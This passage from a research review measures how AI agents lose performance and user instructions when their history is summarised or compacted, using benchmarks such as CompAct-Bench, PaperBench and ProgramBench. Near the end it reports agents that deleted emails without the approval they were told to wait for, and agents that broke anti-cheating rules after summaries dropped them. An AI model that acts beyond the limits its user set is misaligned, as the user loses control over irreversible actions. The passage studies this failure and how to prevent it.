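The fresh message recovered about 94% of the loss for both models. A recap at the end of the conversation contained the same information but recovered 44% for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o. The recap condition differed only in including the earlier conversation, which lowered the score by 18 points for GPT-4o mini and 14 for GPT-4o. If anything, these figures understate the harm, because a conversation counted as a success if the model answered correctly at any turn, which gave the models in the recap condition extra attempts.

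The transcripts suggest that performance fell because models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on that attempt after the user had supplied information that contradicted it. Results also became less consistent, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much performance as the others.

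Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, confirm the drop but dispute its cause. They argue that it comes from a mismatch between what users mean and what models understand, not from a lack of capability. Their method for correcting the mismatch significantly reduced the drop across a range of models. The models Laban and colleagues tested are now well behind the best available, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

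### Instruction files for coding agents

More than 60,000 open-source projects include a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how the project is organised and how to work on it. The harness puts this file into the context at the start of every session, so it works as a permanent handoff note.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the files help. It used 300 established tasks from popular Python projects that had no such file, and 138 new tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written one. Each agent worked with no file, with a file it had generated and, on the 138 new tasks, with the developers' file.

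The files made no significant difference to the success rate. Model-written files lowered it by an average of 0.5 percentage points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. With 138 tasks, a change of 2.4 points is about three tasks per agent, and each agent tried each task only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. The developer-written files did perform significantly better than the model-written ones, though. The increase in cost was clearer. These are the average costs per task on the new set.

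| Agent and model | No file | Model's file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

The agents followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, read more files and used the tools recommended in them, and on the established tasks GPT-5.2 spent 22% more reasoning tokens with a generated file. They did not find the relevant code any sooner, even though most of the generated files included an overview of the project. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when it was already in its context.

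Gloaguen and colleagues point out that models already know the usual Python tools from training, and that the files might matter more for less common languages. Later evidence is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions a study of Codex agents that found savings in time and tokens, but objects that the study did not control for how the file reached the agent. The paper's own experiment tests putting the whole file into the context separately from giving the agent a hint about where to look things up.

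### Does better memory remove the loss?

Developers of memory systems could reasonably reply that a better memory system would avoid these drops in performance by replacing outdated facts and showing the agent only the text it needs.

This is well supported for outdated facts. On the same tasks, the score with memory rose from about 10 points below the memoryless score to 64 points above it once the system could withdraw a record. In AgingBench, a good model that kept its own notes lost very little over 50 sessions, which is also encouraging. *Decision Context* (2026) tested a memory for learned behaviour on 71 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.7. It reports that its system passed every scenario that the agent passed without memory, while each predecessor failed at least one of them.

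Keeping information helps a great deal when the system would otherwise discard it. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with several methods of managing a long history. With a plain log of everything and a text-search tool, the model scored 95 to 97% on a test of recall from long inputs, while the methods that discard information scored at most 21%. On research sessions with several questions, which depend less on exact recall, the log and search tool beat summaries by 8.8 points.

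Experiments on Continual-ARC, the benchmark of recurring puzzles, suggest that a sentence of instruction can be enough to make memory useful. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post, reports results for three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna, with a budget for wrong answers and demonstrations on each puzzle. When the harnesses chose what to save, memory reduced their use of this budget by at most 1.7 points. In one harness, the saved files reached the model almost every time a puzzle came back, but they held only general advice. At low effort, that harness also ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory on, compared with 15.4 times with it off. When told to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the same three harnesses saved between 17 and 62% of the budget that learning could save.

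The reply works less well for the instruction files. Gloaguen and colleagues tried files written by stronger models, which raised success by 2 points on the established tasks and lowered it by 3 on the new ones. Different prompts for writing the files gave no consistent improvement, and file length and the removal of particular kinds of instruction made little difference. Any file probably had little to add because the agent could find most of the information in the project. Results were similar in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, where carried state helped all five research agents reach good solutions sooner but did not consistently improve their final results.

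The multi-turn result doesn't fit the reply easily either. The user's statements were all true, current and in the context, but the model's own earlier guesses misled it. Calling this a failure of selection, on the grounds that a better system would have dropped those guesses, would make every loss count as bad selection, and no experiment could then refute the reply. A more useful version of the reply is that a memory system, fixed in advance, can match the memoryless agent on every kind of task it meets. *Decision Context* comes closest to showing this, on scenarios that its own researchers chose.

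### Choosing the memory to compare against

Comparing an agent that has a badly built memory with one that has none understates how much worse agents perform without memory. In the TEPA test, the agent without memory scored 31% during the reversal. With append-only memory it scored 10 points lower, and with TEPA it scored 64 points higher. A researcher who tested only append-only memory would have concluded that the agent was better off without memory.

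To estimate how much an agent loses by having no memory, researchers therefore need to compare it with the best memory they can build. Reporting the best score from many systems biases the estimate upward, because that score will include some luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the system on one set of tasks and measuring the gain on another. Reporting separate scores for stable and changing periods also helps. TEPA beat append-only memory by only 17 points over the whole stream of tasks, because append-only memory works well until something changes.

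The recovery share is also misleading when the history itself lowers the uninterrupted score. Suppose a researcher used GPT-4o's score of 59.1 in a multi-turn conversation as the score with memory intact. A fresh message with the same facts scored 90.9, so, treated as a summary, it would seem to recover far more than the agent lost without memory. A second reference score, from an agent that starts fresh with a complete and correct statement of what it needs to know, would separate the value of the information from the harm done by the surrounding text.

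The right memory system to compare against depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to switch off the memory in a product they already run needs to know how that memory performs, including its outdated entries. For a proposal to ban memory in general, better systems matter more, because developers would presumably build them if there were no ban.

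## Experiments that interrupt a task and continue from a summary

In the experiments described so far, memory carried over from one task to the next. An agent can also lose its history in the middle of a long task, when the harness compacts it. Researchers can measure the loss by stopping an agent partway, summarizing its work, and letting an agent continue from the summary. The most detailed experiment of this kind is CompAct-Bench, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026.

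### How CompAct-Bench works

The benchmark has 200 tasks. In 79 of them the agent answers a question that takes many web searches (from a test called BrowseComp), in 96 it fixes a bug in an open-source project (from SWE-bench), and in 25 it does office work with files and tools. Every task goes through the same steps:

1. An agent attempts the task three times. Chen and colleagues keep the task only if all three attempts succeed.
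2. They pick one of the successful runs and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. Each task gets only one of these cuts.
3. One of twelve models reads the history up to the cut and writes a summary about 10% as long. If the length is off, the model revises the summary, in up to 30 calls, until it is between 9.7 and 10.3% of the original.
4. The agent from step 1, called the *executor*, receives the original instructions and the summary, and finds the files as they were at the cut. It may take only as many steps as the original run had left.
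5. The executor continues three times from each summary, and the score is the share of continuations that succeed.

The executor is Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding and GPT-5.5 Codex for office work, whichever model wrote the summary. Differences between the twelve models therefore come from their summaries.

### How often the executor succeeded

Averaged over the twelve models that wrote summaries, the executor completed 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, at 68.5%, and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, at 46.0%. With 200 tasks, each of these scores has a margin of error of about six points. The next table breaks the average down by the kind of task and where it was interrupted.

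| Task | Number of tasks | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% | All cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 79 | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% | 43.2% |
| Coding | 96 | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Office work | 25 | 27.1% | 41.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |

The office figures are based on only eight or nine tasks per cut. The opposite trends in search and coding are much better supported. Eleven of the twelve models did worse on search at the last cut than at the first, and all twelve did best on coding at the last cut.

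Longer histories cannot explain this, because the average length of the text to summarise rose in both cases between the first and last cuts, from 8,200 to 29,300 tokens in search and from 2,300 to 5,500 in coding. Within each kind of task, Chen and colleagues found practically no relationship between the length of the history and the success rate.

### Separating the files from the history

This is probably because progress in coding is increasingly saved in the files, while progress in search exists only in the history. To test this, Chen and colleagues also ran the executor with no summary. For coding, they ran it both with the original files and with the files as the earlier work had left them. They recreated the changed files by repeating every command from the original run up to the cut in a fresh copy of the project.

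| What the executor had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original files, no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding: changed files, no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding: changed files and a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search: no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search: a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

In coding, the changed files alone raised the success rate by 18, 23 and 56 percentage points at the three cuts. The original run had edited a file in 30% of the tasks by the first cut and in 88% by the last. With a summary, the executor succeeded 86.9% of the time if the original run had edited at least one file before the cut, and 53.0% if it had not. Whether the original run had tested its edits made almost no difference.

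The summary added about 14 points in coding at the second and third cuts. At the first cut, the executor did slightly worse with a summary than without one, a difference of about one task out of 33. In search, the summary added 26 or 27 points at every cut.

An executor that starts over from the original files faces the same task as in the screening runs, but with fewer steps. With enough steps it would presumably succeed nearly every time. Its score of 15.6% at the last cut therefore measures how often it can do the whole job in a quarter of the steps the original run took. On tasks that an agent can already solve from scratch, forgetting mainly makes the agent use more steps, and in CompAct-Bench it fails if it reaches the step limit before finishing.

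### How much the summary recovered

Taking 100% as the score without an interruption, the summary's recovery share for coding with the files kept is

- (64.0 − 66.7) / (100 − 66.7) = −8% at the first cut
- (72.7 − 58.1) / (100 − 58.1) = 35% at the second
- (86.1 − 71.9) / (100 − 71.9) = 51% at the third

For search, the same calculation gives 36%, 32% and 29%.

But 100% is too high a reference, because a task that an agent solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing the screening. If success rates before the screening were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the tasks that passed would have an average success rate of 80%. The real average is probably higher, because strong agents solve many of these tasks almost every time.

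The step limit lowers the proper reference further. An agent that always solves a task can still take a different number of steps each time. If the original run was typical, a new run from the beginning would need more steps about half the time, and so would fail under a limit set by the original's length. An agent that kept its full history at the cut would have the same problem to a lesser degree. CompAct-Bench does not measure how often such an agent would succeed, as its only score for an agent with its memory intact is the 100% from the screening.

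The table shows how the recovery share changes if the true score without an interruption is 90% or 80%.

| Task and cut | Summary's gain | Share if uninterrupted score is 100% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 25% | −2.7 points | −8% | −12% | −20% |
| Coding, 50% | +14.6 | 35% | 46% | 67% |
| Coding, 75% | +14.2 | 51% | 78% | 175% |
| Search, 25% | +26.0 | 36% | 41% | 49% |
| Search, 50% | +27.2 | 32% | 36% | 42% |
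| Search, 75% | +27.2 | 29% | 33% | 37% |

For late coding tasks, 80% is probably too low a baseline, since the executor reached 86.1% with a summary. With a 90% baseline, the summary would have recovered more than three quarters of the loss. The search figures change much less with the baseline, so a short summary probably does leave most of the loss on search tasks under the strict step limit.

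### A test with the full history as a control

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, work on 75 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They stopped it at up to three points per task: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after the first edit that followed a failed test. This gave 181 interrupted tasks. A second agent then continued from the same files, with either no other information, the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files and remaining uncertainty.

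The second agent ran on Qwen, Gemma or Devstral, which have 24 to 31 billion parameters. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (agent actions and tool results).

| Second agent | Solved, files only | With summary | With full log | Events, files only | With summary | With full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 53 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 44.2% | 49.2% | 49 | 33 | 21 |
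| Devstral | 34.3% | 43.6% | 49.2% | 175 | 123 | 73 |

Losing the history lowered the success rate by 6 to 15 points. The summary recovered 82% of that loss for Qwen, 25% for Gemma and 62% for Devstral. These percentages are rough because the summary's gain was statistically significant only for Devstral. The notes with fixed fields did about as well as the summary.

The effect on effort was much larger and more consistent. Without any history, Qwen needed a median of 99 events to take over a task, almost as many as the 107 in the first agent's complete runs. The summary cut this to 53, a reduction 79% as large as the one from the full log. The summary added about 2,600 characters to the first prompt, compared with about 80,000 for the log.

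This supports the idea that when an agent can read the files, forgetting mostly makes it take extra steps. The comparison with CompAct-Bench is loose, though, because KC and Budathoki used weaker models and did not restrict the tasks to ones that the first agent could solve. In 61 of the 181 cases the first agent had already fixed the bug, so the second agent only had to avoid undoing the fix. Of the 110 unfinished tasks, the second agents solved 14 to 24% with files alone and at most 28% with any form of history. Many of those tasks were probably too hard for these models, with or without memory.

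### How continuations fail

In CompAct-Bench, 92% of failed continuations in search and coding ran out of steps, as did 98% in office work. The rest ended early, usually with a wrong answer. Early endings were most common at the first cut, where they made up 21% of failures in search and 15% in coding.

To see what was wrong with the summaries, Chen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, list everything in each history that the executor would need, an average of 28 items per task. The model then checked each summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%. In a separate step, without access to the summary, the model labelled what the executor did in the continuation.

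These labels suggest that a summary can cause failure in two ways. When it leaves out something important, the executor tends to repeat finished work. Executors did this in 55% of failed continuations, and the rate was 18 percentage points higher when the summary had an important omission. When a summary distorts the goal or a constraint, the executor is more likely to act on an unconfirmed guess as if it were settled. Executors did this in 46% of failed continuations, and the rate was 10.5 points higher when the goal or a constraint was distorted.

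The evidence linking distortion to early answers is weaker. Summaries that presented a guess as settled preceded 57% of the early endings and 46% of the runs that used up their steps. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 67 early endings, so the difference could be due to chance. The figures also cover only failed continuations. If successful ones started from summaries with just as many errors, the errors would not explain the failures.

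In one search task, the agent had to find the name of a yacht that a seabird attacked in 2014. The correct name, Seeker 1, appeared twice in the search results, among spam pages that gave the name as Peregrine. The original agent had noted that the pages were spam. Nine of the twelve summaries left out Seeker 1, and the other three mentioned it only as part of the spam. The executor had three steps left and failed with every summary.

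Another question asked about a school with a Latin name, founded in the 1990s by merging a girls' and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College, which fits the merger but has a Hebrew name. Some summaries presented it as the answer, and with two of them the executor submitted it after two steps. With the others it searched for longer, but most of those continuations ended with a different wrong school. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, one of them because the executor found a web page that reproduced the question.

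*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains why such errors persist. After compaction, the summary is the agent's only record of the history it replaced, so the agent treats everything in it as fact, and the next summary builds on it.

How a summary presents a fact can matter as much as whether it includes the fact. One question was about a medical article with seven authors and a trial that excluded 63 people. The original agent had found an article with the right number of exclusions but eight authors, and had moved on. All twelve summaries recorded that the article had eight authors. Three also recorded that the agent had rejected the article, and one listed the mismatch without suggesting another check. The executor succeeded with all four. The other eight summaries left open whether the article might still be the right one. The executor succeeded with three of these, after 22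 to 36 steps, and ran out of steps, at 39, with the other five. A measure that counted preserved facts would rate all twelve summaries about the same.

Coding agents can also lose what they have learned but not yet written into the files. In one bug fix, the agent had found a helper function it needed but had not edited anything. Eight of the twelve summaries named the function, and the executor fixed the bug with four of those eight. The other four summaries left the function out, and the executor failed with all of them. With one of these, it spent four of its eight steps finding the function again.

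Writing a summary can also help. In the longest search task, the agent had worked through 145 rounds and about 700,000 characters without finding a plausible answer. While summarising this history, GPT-5.6-Sol noticed two search results that the agent had passed over, and the executor confirmed the answer in three steps. The original run had needed 49 more. The executor also succeeded with ten of the other eleven summaries, which condensed what the agent had tried but did not contain the answer.

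### Catching errors in a summary

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, studied compaction in two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, and attributed about 90% of the failures it caused to omissions. In search tasks, 97% of the errors first affected what the agent did in the next step after compaction, and in coding tasks 88% did so within three steps.

The Slipstream system checks summaries before agents use them. The agent continues working from its full history while another copy of the model writes the summary. A language model judge then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps. If the summary lacks something the agent used in those steps, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

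With Qwen3.5-9B and compaction at 6,000 tokens, Slipstream raised the success rate on coding tasks from 22.0% to 30.8%. Across all settings, the gain was 2.6 to 8.8 points in coding and 1.3 to 4.6 points in search. Writing the summary in parallel without checking it saved time but did not improve accuracy. So part of the loss comes from mistakes that a system can catch, at least with small models. Slipstream also eases the condenser's problem in the theory of compaction, because the agent's next few steps show some of what the agent will need.

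### Does CompAct-Bench overstate the loss?

The strict step limit and the 100% reference both make the loss look larger than it would be in most practical settings. The histories were also unusually short. The coding histories averaged between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens at the three cuts, while most harnesses don't compact until a window of 128,000 tokens or more is nearly full. Such short histories are not entirely artificial, though. Chen, Pan and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks.

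A summary 10% as long as the history is not unusually short, since compaction typically removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). But the summaries in CompAct-Bench are short in absolute terms, at about 230 to 550 tokens in coding, or a few paragraphs. A harness that compacts 200,000 tokens to 1% of their length still has a 2,000-token summary, enough for a list of changed files, failed attempts and next steps.

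It is less clear that longer histories would reduce the loss, because they also contain more to preserve. The office tasks had the longest histories, up to 90,000 tokens on average, and the lowest scores, though they also differ from the other tasks in other ways. On much longer runs, Salle and colleagues found that the point at which compaction happened barely affected the scores of two models with million-token windows.

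In some ways CompAct-Bench is easier than real use. The executor always receives the original instructions word for word, so a summary cannot lose the main goal, and no users add requirements along the way. Each run also has only one compaction, while a long job may have many.

### When nearly every line matters

Summaries should do worst when a task needs almost all the details in a long text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested an agent that reads a text until its context window is full, summarises what it has read and continues. GPT-5 gave the final answers, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries to save money.

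On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent receives 1,000 documents and answers a question that depends on only a few of them. On OOLONG, it labels and counts nearly all the entries in a list. On OOLONG-Pairs, it considers nearly all pairs of entries. The table shows scores out of 100.

| GPT-5 with | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
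| The whole text in one prompt | 0.0 (too long to fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive language model | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The score of 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs shows that the task is too hard for GPT-5 to do by reading alone, because GPT-5 scored just as badly when given the whole text. The text takes up only about an eighth of GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so the agent probably never had to compact it. The difference between 70.5 and 0.1 therefore doesn't show that summaries work when a few details matter and fail completely when all of them do. On OOLONG, which also fits in the window, compaction made no clear difference either.

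Zhang and colleagues' proposed method, the recursive language model, did far better on the same text. It stores the text as a variable in a programming environment, where GPT-5 writes code to go through it and calls another model on the pieces. The full text stays available outside the context window, much as a half-finished program stays on disk for a coding agent.

The test by Tirmazi and colleagues with 15,000 web addresses is better evidence that a summary fails when every item matters, because the model in that test did well with the full list in its context.

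## Experiments with repeated compaction in tasks that last hours

CompAct-Bench interrupts each task once, usually after a few thousand tokens of work. An agent that works for hours may compact its history many times, writing each new summary from the previous one plus whatever has happened since. Errors can build up from one summary to the next, but the agent also has more time to repair them by rereading its files and repeating tests. To measure the combined effect, Salle and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks with time limits of six to ten hours.

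### Compacting early or late

All the agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness, so that only the compaction settings differed. They worked on three kinds of task:

- *PaperBench*: the agent writes code to replicate a machine-learning paper, and a language model grades the code against a detailed rubric. The experiment used three of the 20 papers.
- *ProgramBench*: the agent can run a program but not see its source code, and has to write its own version. The score is the share of tests the new version passes. The experiment used two programs, both file managers for the command line.
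- *PostTrainBench*: the agent improves a small language model by training it further on a single GPU. The experiment used two models and three target tests.

Each agent attempted each task twice per setting. The harness compacted the history whenever it reached a threshold, which ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The table shows the average number of compactions per run over all three benchmarks.

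| Threshold (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| 200,000 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every compaction threshold, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a context window of 400,000 tokens, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above but only 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed flat across thresholds. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show an effect of the threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction.

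Each PaperBench score at a given threshold comes from only six runs. If scores from repeated runs on the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.1 (an assumed figure), two settings would have to differ by about 0.11 before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Repeated compaction could therefore lower the two newer models' PaperBench scores by several points, and six runs would be too few to show it. The scores also include only runs that ended in a valid submission. Many runs on the other two benchmarks didn't, although no compaction method failed consistently more often than the rest.

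GPT-5.3-Codex may have done worse because newer models write better summaries and recover their place more easily after a compaction, or because models with million-token windows had more practice in training at continuing from a summary. Salle and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. They also noticed that the GPT-5.3-Codex runs with the most compactions spent much of their time rerunning the same tests and rereading files. Such loops fill the context and so cause more compactions, but a poor summary could also have started them.

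### Five ways to compact

Salle and colleagues also compared five methods at the 160,000-token threshold. In the standard method, self-summarisation, the model that does the task also writes the summary. The others were:

- *Hiding old tool outputs*: the harness keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. When this no longer frees enough space, the model summarises as usual.
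- *Saving the history*: the harness writes the full history to a file before each summary and tells the agent where the file is.
- *Deleting old reasoning*: the harness removes the model's earlier reasoning before it writes the summary.
- *Using a small model*: Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary.

No method clearly beat self-summarisation on any of the benchmarks. The differences on PaperBench were these:

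| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | (baseline) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Hiding old tool outputs | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Saving the history | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
| Deleting old reasoning | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Using a small model | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

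Summaries written by the small model, Haiku, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 16 points and GPT-5.3-Codex's by 20 points, but did not measurably lower Opus 4.6's. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which may partly explain the difference.

Surprisingly, saving the full history didn't help, even though nothing is then lost for good. But the agent has to realise that something is missing before it looks for it, and it is hard to tell from a summary what was left out. On these tasks, the agent's own files may also have contained most of what it needed.

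### Rules that the summaries leave out

A benchmark score measures how far the agent got with its task, but usually not whether it followed instructions. ProgramBench can be used to check this because its task prompt has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. In this harness, the summary replaces the whole history, including the task prompt, so the agent still has a rule after compaction only if it repeated the rule in the summary.

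Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every summary for the three rules. The rules were often missing, even though the instructions for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
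| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

A person labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets mostly agreed. When they differed, the model had usually marked a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably slightly larger than measured.

The first summary in a run left out 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. About 69% of the rules survived the first compaction and 36% the tenth. If every compaction lost rules as fast as the first, only about 2% would be left after ten. Rules that make it into the first summary therefore tend to last, disappearing at roughly 7% per compaction after that. The rate for any one model may be lower, because the runs with many compactions came mostly from the two GPT models, which left out more rules from the start.

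### Instructions from real users

Salle and colleagues studied what compaction loses when users add and change instructions along the way. They took 44 coding sessions, each with at least one compaction, from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction, and a second step checked whether the next summary preserved them.

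The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. They lost 6% of the feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Using a model from another company as the judge gave a higher overall loss, 24.5% instead of 19%, with the same contrast between categories.

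An agent can often recover a feature requirement from half-finished code, but code rarely records that the user wanted to approve each step. *Slipstream* (Chen et al.) describes an agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The agent followed a summary with the instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the program broke.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much larger losses. They inserted single instructions, such as a request not to delete emails without confirmation, into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods they tested preserved 17% of these instructions on average, but that average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but the share it kept ranged from 98% on one kind of history to 6.7% on another. No method kept more than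 28.6% of another 126 constraints, which occurred naturally in software issues.

Several differences could explain why the SWE-chat sessions lost so much less. Over a third of their constraints were feature requirements, which summaries tend to keep, though about 74% of the other constraints also survived. The sessions came from Claude Code, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models. They also inserted most of their instructions into existing conversations, where the instructions may have looked less relevant than requests a user made during the work. Both groups agree that instructions about how to work are among the easiest to lose.

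The better methods also kept fewer instructions from longer histories of tool use, about 90% at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000. Compacting earlier might therefore protect instructions better, but it also means compacting more often, and each compaction can lose more of them. Users can help a little by marking an instruction as important and saying that it applies for the rest of the session, which raised retention from 24% to 37% with the gpt-oss-120b model and one summary prompt.

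### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

A missing rule causes no harm if it never becomes relevant, or if the agent would have behaved properly anyway. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions afterward.

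Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8%). The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds, each run with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue, so they were not independent tests.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, recovering 57% of the loss. Deletions still occurred in 13 sessions, so forgetting the instruction was probably not the only problem. In one session, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

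The evidence from long coding tasks is weaker. Salle and colleagues looked at ProgramBench runs in which the agent had not broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had left it out and 0.3% of cases where it had kept it. With only 26 violations, the difference could easily be chance. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). That difference isn't statistically significant either.

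Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs. In 10 of them it did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps, so forgetting can't explain those violations. The GPT models mostly broke rules that an earlier summary had left out, but their summaries left out most rules anyway.

Ordinary scores on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench stayed within 0.07 of the task average regardless of the number of compactions. When runs that broke a rule counted as zero, scores were 0.03 below average for runs with no compaction and 0.28 below for runs with 32 or more. Compaction may not have caused this drop, because longer runs have both more compactions and more opportunities to break rules.

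Developers can avoid much of this loss with little extra computation by storing instructions separately from the summary. The harness can put the original task prompt back after every compaction, as CompAct-Bench does. For instructions that users add later, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which they attached to the summary. The list preserved 90 to 95% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, an agent with only the summary chose the answer that followed the instruction 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the list attached, it did so 93 to 96% of the time.

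### Hiding old tool outputs

Tool results, such as file contents and test output, usually make up most of an agent's history. Instead of summarising the history, one can delete the old tool results and keep everything else. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), cited by Salle and colleagues, compared the two methods on SWE-bench Verified. Agents solved as many tasks when a placeholder replaced tool outputs older than a fixed number of turns as when a model wrote summaries, and the placeholder method cost less.

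This fits the theory that forgetting does the least harm when an agent can get the information again. The placeholder leaves the tool's name and arguments in the context, so the agent has a record of what it looked at and can look again. The user's messages and the agent's reasoning also stay in the context. Anthropic reported that clearing tool results improved its score on an internal test of search agents by 29%.

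However, the tasks in *The Complexity Trap* were much shorter than those in PaperBench or ProgramBench. On a longer job, the messages and reasoning that remain will eventually fill the window too, so Salle and colleagues combined the method with summaries. The combination did about as well as summaries alone.

### Training models to summarise

Training models to do compaction may also make them better at it. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) first tested how much the writer of the summary matters. Three models, including GLM-4.7-Flash itself, wrote summaries for the same GLM-4.7-Flash agent. The agent solved 49.0% of 200 bug-fixing tasks with the worst summaries, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with the best. The difference between best and worst is only 13 tasks, so it could be partly chance.

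They then trained models by reinforcement learning. When an agent filled its context, it wrote a summary and continued from that summary and its last two turns, up to three times per task. Training rewarded both the agent's actions and its summaries according to whether it solved the task. The table shows results for a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with and without this training. The second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, consists of command-line tasks.

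| Training | Context during the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 tokens, run ends when full | 57.8% | 18.0% |
| None | 80,000 tokens, up to three compactions | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| None | 160,000 tokens, no compaction | 59.5% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with a 160,000-token window | 160,000 tokens, no compaction | 64.0% | 22.1% |
| With compaction, rewarding actions only | 80,000 tokens, up to three compactions | 64.5% | 21.7% |
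| With compaction, rewarding actions and summaries | 80,000 tokens, up to three compactions | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| With compaction, rewarding actions and summaries | 160,000 tokens, no compaction | 61.8% | 24.2% |

The second and third rows are the closest thing here to a controlled test of how compaction affects performance on long coding tasks. Even without special training, an agent that compacted at 80,000 tokens did as well as one with twice the context window and no compaction. But tasks that fit in 80,000 tokens run the same way in both conditions, so including them makes any effect of compaction look smaller.

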